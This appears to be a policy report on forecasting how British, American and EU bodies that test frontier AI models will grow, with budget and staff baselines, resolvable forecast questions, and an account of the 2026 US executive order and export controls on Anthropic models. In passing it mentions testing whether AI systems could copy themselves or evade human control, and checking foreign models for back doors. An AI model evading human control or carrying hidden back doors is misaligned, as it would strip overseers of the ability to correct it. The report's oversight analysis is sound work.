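# Forecasting government capacity growth for frontier AI oversight

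## What oversight capacity is and how to count it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or look for ways to break into a computer network. Developers train the model on very large amounts of data instead of programming each ability separately, then test it to find out what it can do. As a result, a dangerous ability can surprise even the company, and outsiders learn of it later.

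Oversight capacity is a government's ability to test, understand and constrain frontier AI. The argument for a state having its own capacity is that the firm that knows most about a model also earns money by releasing it. A minister without technical staff can ask the firm whether the model is safe but cannot check the answer. In late November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. He also had a briefing letter from the government's own testers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and he asked them to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations"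 and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

A government could pay outside laboratories to do much of this testing. But tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyber attacks draw on secrets that states are reluctant to share with contractors, and someone in government must still be able to interpret the results.

### The three main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. By its own account, it tests leading models before and after companies release them, briefs British and allied policymakers, and funds outside research through grants. Its researchers study how much AI systems help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a system could copy itself or evade human control. It cannot fine anyone, stop a release or order a company to hand over a model,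 so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes it industry's main point of contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and is supposed to guard American firms against burdensome regulation abroad. None of this binds companies. The Commerce Department can bind them through export controls, which it used in 2026 to block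 two Anthropic models, but the centre does not have that power.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists powers to evaluate models, to request information and corrective measures from the companies that provide them, and to apply sanctions. The office also promotes the use of AI by European industry, so its size is a poor guide to how much supervising it does.

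### Who needs the forecast

Legislators have to decide how much work to give these bodies. One American draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US centre license and oversee the independent organisations that audit frontier companies. A legislator who expects the centre to stay small should either fund this duty in the same bill or leave the duty out. One who expects the centre to grow quickly can assign the duty now and rely on later hiring to meet it.

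A charitable funder can use the forecast to decide what to fund. If state capacity will stay low, independent testing groups fill a gap and deserve long grants. If governments are about to hire hundreds of engineers, the same grants will drive up salaries for people governments also want to hire, and the money is better spent on training new specialists.

Forecasting the growth of oversight capacity matters most to someone choosing a career. People who join a growing body early tend to end up running parts of it, but if the body loses its political patron, they may be looking for work within two years. If the work is moving into intelligence and defence, it makes sense to apply for a security clearance early and accept having few publications.

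### Three expectations

Some expect public alarm to bring large state capacity. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, who said that policy changes little for long periods and then changes quickly, and that a frightening incident could produce sudden interest in "beefing up" the US centre. On this view, a body's present size matters less than whether it exists when the alarm comes, because an existing body is the obvious place to put the money. Events in Britain offer some support. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an October 2026 package that included an additional £120 million for UK AISI. A month later, after an attack on the work and pensions ministry that he thought AI tools had enabled, Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's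 agenda.

Others expect hiring, pay and politics to keep capacity small whatever ministers announce. A government can find money more easily than it can find engineers, whom AI companies also want, and the next administration can undo the work. In the United States, for example, the White House removed the new head of CAISI, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November the centre had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept even sympathetic lawmakers from writing more than $20 million for the centre into a House bill.

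Capacity is also expected to grow inside security agencies, out of public view. These agencies already have cleared staff, secure computers and knowledge of the relevant weapons. Members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the US centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

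A forecaster who watches only the civilian bodies cannot tell whether capacity is staying small or growing in secret, because published budgets and headcounts will stay flat in the first case and may stay flat in the second. Different views can also be right in different countries at once, or in the same country at different times.

### The six parts

Oversight capacity has six parts: money, technical staff, compute, model access, legal powers and influence on decisions.

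Money is what a body can spend on oversight in one financial year. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who can build and run tests on AI models, excluding policy, legal and support staff. Money and staff numbers often grow at different rates, because a government can grant the money in a day but take a year to fill the posts.

Compute is processing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Testers need it to run a model through thousands of attempts at a task, and need more for research that involves training models. The useful measure is how much a body can use in a year. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing programmes, but that is the value of the programmes, not the institute's share. Model access covers which models a body may test, how long before release it may test them, whether the company's safeguards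 are on or off, and how much the company reveals about how it built them. Two bodies may both report "pre-deployment access" when one had the model for a month and the other for a weekend.

Legal powers let a body compel disclosure, a test, a change to the model or a fine. A body has influence on decisions if decision-makers act differently because of what the testers found. This influence leaves fewer traces than the other parts of oversight capacity, although appointments hint at it. For example, in September 2026 UK AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce at the centre of government, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

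No single component of oversight capacity is an adequate measure of the whole, as the American export controls of 2026 show most clearly. According to Transformer, CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and it appears to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the government forced that model offline. CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it, which a count of staff or models tested would not show. UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI had, but it feeds its findings into other regulators' work and has partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The EU AI Office has the powers that both lack, but such powers are of little use without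 people who can run the tests needed to justify using them.

It is better to forecast the six parts of oversight capacity separately than to combine them into an index. The usual method, averaging, is misleading. Suppose a body scores 0.9 out of 1 on five parts and 0 on model access. Its average is 0.75, which looks healthy even though the body cannot test any unreleased model. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0, which is too harsh because the body can still test models after release and brief ministers. The parts are mostly complements, but some can replace each other. For example, voluntary agreements have given UK AISI much of the access that a legal power would have given it.

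Counting each part of capacity separately also shows when a gain in one comes with a loss in another. The plan that Reuters relayed would move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That might give them more influence while taking experienced staff away from the centre, and no budget figure would change.

### Four ways to miscount

The most common mistake is to count everyone in an AI office as safety staff. The EU AI Office has more than 125 employees, among whom the European Commission includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. Of its six units, one is called "AI Safety" and another handles regulation and compliance. The other four work on robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Comparing the whole office with UK AISI's technical staff therefore includes non-technical employees on the EU side only.

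Counting loans as income can also distort forecasts. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which combines $10 million that Congress appropriated with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that the centre draws over two years. Only the appropriation is a fair base for projecting yearly income. If the loan runs out and Congress then appropriates $12 million, a forecaster who started from $15 million will record a 20% cut, even though the appropriation rose by 20%.

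The US centre has had three names since its founding, so anyone who counts foundings from headlines will count three American institutes instead of one. The latest change followed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Control of a body can also change without a change of name. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials of the centre had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. The centre kept its name and its place in the Commerce Department.

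Last, a funding announcement can give a misleading picture of spending. In 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for UK AISI, in a story about extra money for its parent department. That October, DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then housed the institute, published allocations showing that this was £60 million a year for four years, down from £66 million in 2025-26. The budget would therefore fall by about 9 per cent in cash terms and then stay flat. According to a footnote to the table, the money is for maintaining current operations.

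Bundled funding makes this worse. The Prime Minister's Office has since spoken of "another £500 million" from the October 2026 Budget, but that total also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It very probably includes the £120 million for UK AISI too, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. New bodies need the same caution. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), but the announcement alone added no engineers or chips.

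### Questions with answers

A usable forecast question names a date, a source and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. "Will states build capacity?" has none of these, so people could disagree about the answer. The five questions below cover four of the six parts and all three jurisdictions. Some refer to authorizations, which permit a programme in the US Congress, and appropriations, which fund it. Others refer to system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks.

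| Part | Question | Date | Source | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money (UK) | Does UK AISI's planned budget for 2028-29 exceed £100 million in the department's published allocations? | 31 March 2028 | Latest allocation table from the department responsible for UK AISI | The single-year figure for the institute or its successor, in cash terms. Press releases and multi-year totals do not count. |
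| Money (US) | Does Congress appropriate more than $20 million for the US centre for fiscal year 2028? | 31 March 2028 | The appropriations act and its explanatory statement | Authorizations and loans do not count. If only a stopgap funding law is in force on the date, the answer is no. |
| Technical staff (UK) | Does UK AISI report at least 200 technical staff? | 31 December 2027 | The institute's website or annual report; failing those, a ministerial answer to Parliament | Policy and operations staff do not count. A figure such as "150+" counts as 150. |
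| Model access (US) | Do at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit the US centre with finding a specific vulnerability before a release? | 31 December 2027 | System cards that the companies publish during 2027 | The card must name the centre. A general statement that "government partners" tested the model does not count. |
| Legal powers (EU) | Does the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model, or formally require it to take corrective measures, under the AI Act? | 31 December 2028 | The Commission's published decisions and press releases | The provider must have a name. Opening an inquiry does not count, nor do fines under competition or privacy law. |

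The criterion for the British budget question refers to whichever department is responsible, because naming one could make the question impossible to resolve. In July 2026 the government split up DSIT and moved UK AISI, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. A criterion that specified "in DSIT's published allocations" would now depend on a table that DSIT will never publish.

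HM Treasury announced the £120 million without saying what period it covers, although the same package gives £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs. Whether the new money takes the total for 2028-29 above the £100 million threshold depends on that period. The existing plan for that year is £60 million. If the new money is additional and spread evenly over four years that include 2028-29, the year's total is £90 million. Over three years it is exactly £100 million, which still does not exceed the threshold. Over two years it is £120 million, which does. The plan could be revised again at the next spending review, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) places in 2027.

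A yes answer would still be about plans, since DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and would not necessarily match what it spent. Anyone who cares about actual spending needs a companion question that can be answered from the institute's accounts, which would mean a longer wait.

The other questions also have weak points. UK AISI's website lists its technical staff as "100+", which could stay unchanged even if the true number doubled. The system-card question measures access and a little influence together, but it works even while the US centre publishes nothing. Transformer found that the cards for GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The European question measures the use of a power rather than its strength, since a company that complies early gives the Commission no reason to act.

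The table has no row for compute or influence. Compute is missing because there is no regularly published figure for how much each body uses. Influence is missing because measuring it takes judgement. A forecaster can name three readers in advance and have them vote on whether a government decision followed from a tester's finding, but the Mythos episode suggests that they would be basing their votes on leaks.

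## Budgets and staff of the civilian oversight bodies today

Money and technical staff have the best public records of the six parts of oversight capacity, but the three governments report them differently. Britain publishes the AI Security Institute's budget and a minimum count of its technical staff. Congress sets an amount for the American centre, but outsiders have to estimate its staff numbers. The European Commission gives staff numbers for each unit, but includes the money for supervising AI models in the budget of a much larger directorate. Every figure in a baseline therefore needs a date and a source, and some entries will be estimates.

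### United Kingdom

DSIT allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for 2026-27 (the year ending March 2027), before the October 2026 addition. As of December 2026, the institute's website still gives the 2025-26 figure of £66 million as its budget "per financial year" and describes the institute as part of DSIT, which the government broke up in July 2026.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister said the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, 2026). This figure is more recent than the website's "100+" but no more exact, and the minister's office may well have got it from the institute.

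The institute's total staff is less certain. Its own count for August 2025, given in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that autumn, was about 250 people, of whom about 90 were technical. That count is more than a year old, but it is still a better figure than the "roughly 100 employees" that The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported for May 2026. The newspaper probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total. If both figures were right, the institute would have lost more than half its people in nine months and almost everyone left would be technical, yet it still lists policy, operations and strategy teams.

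The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. Transformer puts its starting money at £100 million. That was a launch sum rather than an annual budget, so the later £66 million for a single year was not a cut. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and much weaker evidence than a government document, gives at least 30 technical staff in mid-2024. The number roughly tripled in about 14 months, to 90 in August 2025. In the next 14 months it rose to "over a hundred", an increase of perhaps a tenth or somewhat more. At the earlier pace it would have reached about 270 by October 2026, and a minister would be unlikely to describe 270 experts as "over a hundred".

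The forecast depends heavily on which period's growth rate is used. From mid-2024 to October 2026, technical staff grew by an average of about 68 per cent a year, which would take 100 people to about 183 by the end of 2027. The rate since August 2025, about 9 per cent a year, would take them to 111. Neither reaches the 200 in the British staffing question, although the true starting number may be well above 100. The slower rate is the better default because the budget stopped growing in that period. New funding would be the main reason to assume faster growth.

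### United States

The usual figure for CAISI's funding in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, is $15 million, which combines a $10 million appropriation with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the appropriation more cautiously as "up to" $10 million.

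Both parts of the sum are uncertain. The $10 million is a ceiling, as "up to" indicates, so the centre may have received less. Splitting the loan evenly between its two years is an accounting convenience. If the centre drew $3 million in the first year and $7 million in the second, it could have spent $17 million in 2026. The loan also had a narrower purpose, because the fund approved it before the centre became CAISI. It was for evaluating AI models and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. IFP includes it because this work overlaps with the centre's current tasks. The loan's two-year period has now ended.

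*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an April blog post (Cummings, 2026), puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding much higher, at $55 million. The lower figure is far more likely to be right, because Transformer also reported a $10 million appropriation and, according to IFP, the President's 2027 budget request lists the centre's existing base as $11 million. The $55 million may cover AI work across all of NIST.

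NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists five technical teams and one partnerships team. It describes the teams as small but gives no total headcount, and it lists none of them as hiring.

Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That would mean CAISI had fewer than about 83 employees if the comparison covers all staff (250 divided by 3), or fewer than about 33 technical staff if it covers only them (100 divided by 3).

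The budget helps to choose between these readings. IFP's cost model prices one employee at about $350,000 a year, which is a senior federal salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. The model then adds 10 per cent for further overheads. On that subtotal it adds another 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for compute. Each dollar of staff cost therefore brings about 30 cents of other spending:

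1.10 × 1.18 = 1.298

Dividing $15 million by 1.298 leaves $11.6 million for staff, enough for 33 people at $350,000 each. On the same assumptions, a staff of 83 would cost about $38 million a year. CAISI could have had that many only if each person cost much less than $350,000, or if other agencies or other parts of NIST paid for many of them.

IFP assumes between six and ten technical employees for every support employee, which would make 28 to 30 of CAISI's 33 staff technical. It names UK AISI as an organisation with a similar ratio, but the institute's own count of 90 technical staff out of 250 is closer to one technical employee for every two others. Part of the difference may be that IFP leaves policy staff out of "support". With the British mix, CAISI would have only about 12 technical staff, or two or three for each technical team, which seems too few for the work that NIST lists.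 The best estimate is about 30 technical staff, but anything from a dozen to 40 is possible. The White House's plan to take three senior officials from the centre, which Reuters relayed in October, would remove about a tenth of the staff.

### European Union

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary answer that the Commission's AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She was replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

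The ratio of 40 in 140 is a poor measure of how much of the office does oversight, because it leaves out the lawyers and policy staff who handle enforcement in another unit and includes some non-technical staff in the safety unit. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, obtained a fuller breakdown from a Commission official at the end of July. The office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. These two enforcement units therefore had 72 staff, just under half the total.

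Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit two days before Soares's article. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people across the two units. A few departures can produce differences of this size, as can including or excluding people on temporary assignment, so a fall from "over 40" in June to 38 in July is not good evidence that the safety unit is shrinking. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is about the size of either unit alone, so it probably leaves out half of the relevant staff. The European Commission's web page for the office gives a figure of "more than 125", which is out of date.

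As of August 2026, the European Commission had not added the 38 AI Office posts reported around that time, but it planned to add about 40 in 2027. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission estimated about 40 openings over 2027, took applications until 8 September 2026, and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. The figure of 38 appeared in an Associated Press article, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), which said the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies. A day earlier, Soares had described the same number as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

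Only some of the Commission's 40 planned posts are for technology specialists. The rest are for legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and the notice does not give the number of each. The contracts run for one year at first, with extensions up to six. Filling every post would expand the two enforcement units from 72 people to 112, an increase of 56 per cent, if nobody left. The EU's institutions agreed the 2027 budget on 11 November (EUbusiness, *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget*, 2026), but that does not by itself guarantee posts in one office, so the baseline should exclude the planned hires until they start work.

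The European AI Office has hired more slowly than it planned, which is a reason for caution. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reports that it had more than 100 experts a year after its launch in June 2024. In autumn 2025 Transformer reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. By late July 2026 the office had 145, so it had added about 20 people in roughly ten months after planning to add 35 in about three. In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more. Some of these plans probably overlap, so a forecaster should not add them together.

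Budget data are the weakest part of the European record. Transformer quotes a figure of €46.5 million for the EU AI Office from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the £100 million with which UK AISI began. The €46.5 million covers the whole office, including the units that promote AI, and is not clearly an annual amount. Euronews (2024) reported before the launch that the Commission expected no additional financing for the office in the EU's 2021-2027 budget and planned to staff it with 80 recruits and 20 existing Commission employees. Without additional financing, the office would have to draw on existing budgets, which makes its cost hard to separate from the rest of the directorate's.

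The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement. The two units' total of 72 staff excludes these experts because the panel is an advisory body. Including them would raise the total to 132.

### The baseline

The table gives the most useful figure for each item. "High" reliability means a forecaster can use the number as it stands, and "low" means they should use it only as a range.

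| Body | Item | Figure | Date | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Annual money | £66 million | 2025-26 | DSIT | High as a budget; actual spending may differ |
| UK AISI | Annual money | £60 million | 2026-27 | DSIT | Medium: the plan predates the October 2026 addition |
| UK AISI | Total staff | About 250 | August 2025 | Transformer | Medium: the institute's own count, but old |
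| UK AISI | Technical staff | More than 100 | October 2026 | Narayan | High as a minimum |
| CAISI | Annual money | Up to $15 million | Fiscal 2026 | IFP | Medium: $5 million is half of a loan |
| CAISI | Total staff | About 33 | Fiscal 2026 | Estimate from IFP's cost model | Low |
| CAISI | Technical staff | About 30 (12 to 40) | Fiscal 2026 | Estimate from IFP and Transformer | Low |
| EU AI Office | Money | €46.5 million | Around launch | Transformer | Low: not clearly annual |
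| EU AI Office | Total staff | 145 | July 2026 | Soares | High |
| EU enforcement units | Total staff | 72 | July 2026 | Soares | High |
| EU AI safety unit | Technical staff | 20 to 38 | June to July 2026 | Pisonero Hernández and Soares | Medium: "the majority" of the unit |

### Smaller institutes and state offices

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 10 other countries with organisations like UK AISI, including France and Japan, and note that Britain often helped to set them up. They cite a British government notice about an agreement to launch a network of institutes, so the count may include countries that had only promised an institute at the time.

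Few of these bodies resemble UK AISI in form. Japan placed its institute inside a public information-technology agency, South Korea inside a state electronics research institute, and Singapore in a university research centre. France, India and China each linked existing institutions into a network instead of building one large new organisation. In such arrangements, a researcher may be employed by the host and work for the institute only part of the week, so a reported staff of 30 could mean 30 full-time testers in one country and 30 part-time contributors in another.

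Founding announcements give a rough sense of scale, though they don't show what the institutes spend now. Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for an institute, averaging C$10 million a year, or roughly half of CAISI's $15 million. Australia's government announced A$29.9 million for its institute in 2025.

California and New York have given frontier AI oversight to agencies that also do other work. California's frontier AI law requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's law places an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Both agencies have large staffs for unrelated work, so only the people assigned to AI belong in the count. If a forecaster has no current figure for a small body, the entry should stay blank, because a zero would make the first published headcount look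 like sudden growth.

### Spending per technical employee

UK AISI's budget of £66 million for 2025-26 is $89 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, $1.35 to the pound. UK AISI had 90 technical staff in August 2025, during the same financial year, so its budget was about $990,000 per technical staff member. CAISI's $15 million, divided among an estimated 30 technical staff, is $500,000 per technical staff member.

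Britain therefore appears to spend twice as much on each technical employee, but mainly because its budget also covers other staff. The British budget comes to $356,000 for each of its 250 employees, compared with about $455,000 for each of 33 in the United States, so the United States spends more per employee overall. UK AISI also funds research elsewhere, advertising more than £15 million in grants, apparently over several years. If it had paid out £15 million in 2025-26 alone, the remaining £51 million would still come to about $765,000 for each technical employee.

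The American figure of $455,000 a head largely restates IFP's assumed costs, because the estimate of 33 people comes from dividing the budget by those costs. Transformer's staff ratio offers a partial check. If it refers to technical staff, CAISI had fewer than about 33 of them and spent more than about $450,000 on each. If CAISI had only 12, it spent $1.25 million on each, which is above the British figure. The claim that Britain spends more per technical employee is therefore tentative.

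The EU's €46.5 million can't be used for this calculation because it covers the whole office for an uncertain period, but salaries allow a rough estimate. Transformer found the office advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. At those rates, the 72 people in the enforcement units would together earn $4 million to $8.6 million a year. The true cost is higher because senior staff earn more and the estimate excludes buildings, contractors and compute.

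These sums are small compared with pay at the frontier companies. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top firms can easily earn seven figures, and that some packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars. At $1 million a person, UK AISI's entire 2025-26 budget would pay for 89 such workers. That is about as many technical staff as it had, and it would leave nothing for its other 160 people, compute or grants. CAISI's budget would pay for 15, and the estimated salaries of the EU's enforcement units would pay for between four and eight.

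The largest pay packages for individual researchers exceed the entire annual budgets of some public oversight bodies. A package of $200 million over four years, for example, would pay one researcher $50 million a year, which is more than three times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 and over half of UK AISI's budget for 2025-26.

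## What national-security agencies contribute

The baseline so far excludes security agencies, which also employ people who can test AI models. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the classified design work can tell whether the explanation is right.

### Who can do what

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its staff know of unpublished software flaws, so they can test a model's hacking ability more realistically than a civilian team could. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the NSA's AI Security Center, along with the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial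 Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include joint testing.

The NSA is also a customer. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), it uses Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. People doing that work learn what a model can do, but they are not overseeing it, so a count of oversight staff should include only those who test models for danger.

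The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian federal agencies to fix a security flaw, and it helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend against cyberattacks. It is well placed to act on a warning about a model's hacking ability, although it had to wait for access to Mythos. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The wider intelligence community can find out what foreign developers are building, which no voluntary agreement with an American company would reveal.

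In Britain, GCHQ combines signals intelligence with cyber defence, and its National Cyber Security Centre deals with the public and companies. UK AISI leads model testing and draws on both. The United States had a similar arrangement but has moved away from it. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute chaired a new taskforce on AI and national security that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. By May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

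### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump settled much of that dispute in the NSA's favour with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and a May draft left out even that, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

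The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they search for software flaws and release fixes. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name GOLD EAGLE. Companies that share information through the clearinghouse rely on legal protections that Congress let lapse for about six weeks in 2025 and has since renewed only for short periods, as the campaign group Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sets out.

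The same three agencies had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before those partners do, so its access may begin well before the public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected a draft allowing 90 days because, he said, he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

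The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the NSA can label a model whether or not its developer takes part. The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Open-weight models, which others can download and modify, would also fall outside it, because the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would not include such models.

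The White House has not published the framework. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework requires high-security storage and detailed access logs, and that officials from several agencies share the reviews. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) found that people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine their models, or how officials defined a covered model.

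Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although a White House official had told reporters on 3 August that the framework was unclassified.

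### A test case: the June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models by another route. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Mythos or Fable. Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes to comply and the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

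The Commerce Department formally made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who weighed in: the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides. None of them worked for the NSA, CISA or CAISI. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, which suggests that the agency was not directing events.

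Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he denied that the letter was based on a phone call. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. Its head, Chris Fall, did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials until the following Monday.

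The Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed Commerce to help reopen access. Commerce first allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then, but Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded officials, according to its article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. CAISI could not explain this publicly because the administration had halted its publications in June.

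Kessler's testimony and Transformer's account can both be true if CAISI supplied evidence of danger and others chose the response. Neither source is neutral, since Kessler had a reason to present the decision as technical and Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources. In both accounts, officials outside CAISI made the choice, so doubling its staff would probably not have changed the outcome.

The episode also made it harder for companies to opt out of the voluntary framework. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should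 Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. For forecasters, this means a government can gain power over AI companies very quickly and without hiring anyone.

### Cuts at CISA and in intelligence coordination

The order gave CISA new work while the agency was recovering from deep cuts. In August, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the agency's workforce, had left or lost their jobs since Trump took office. That implies a fall from roughly 3,000 people to 2,000. In March, the acting director, Nick Andersen, had planned to hire about 300.

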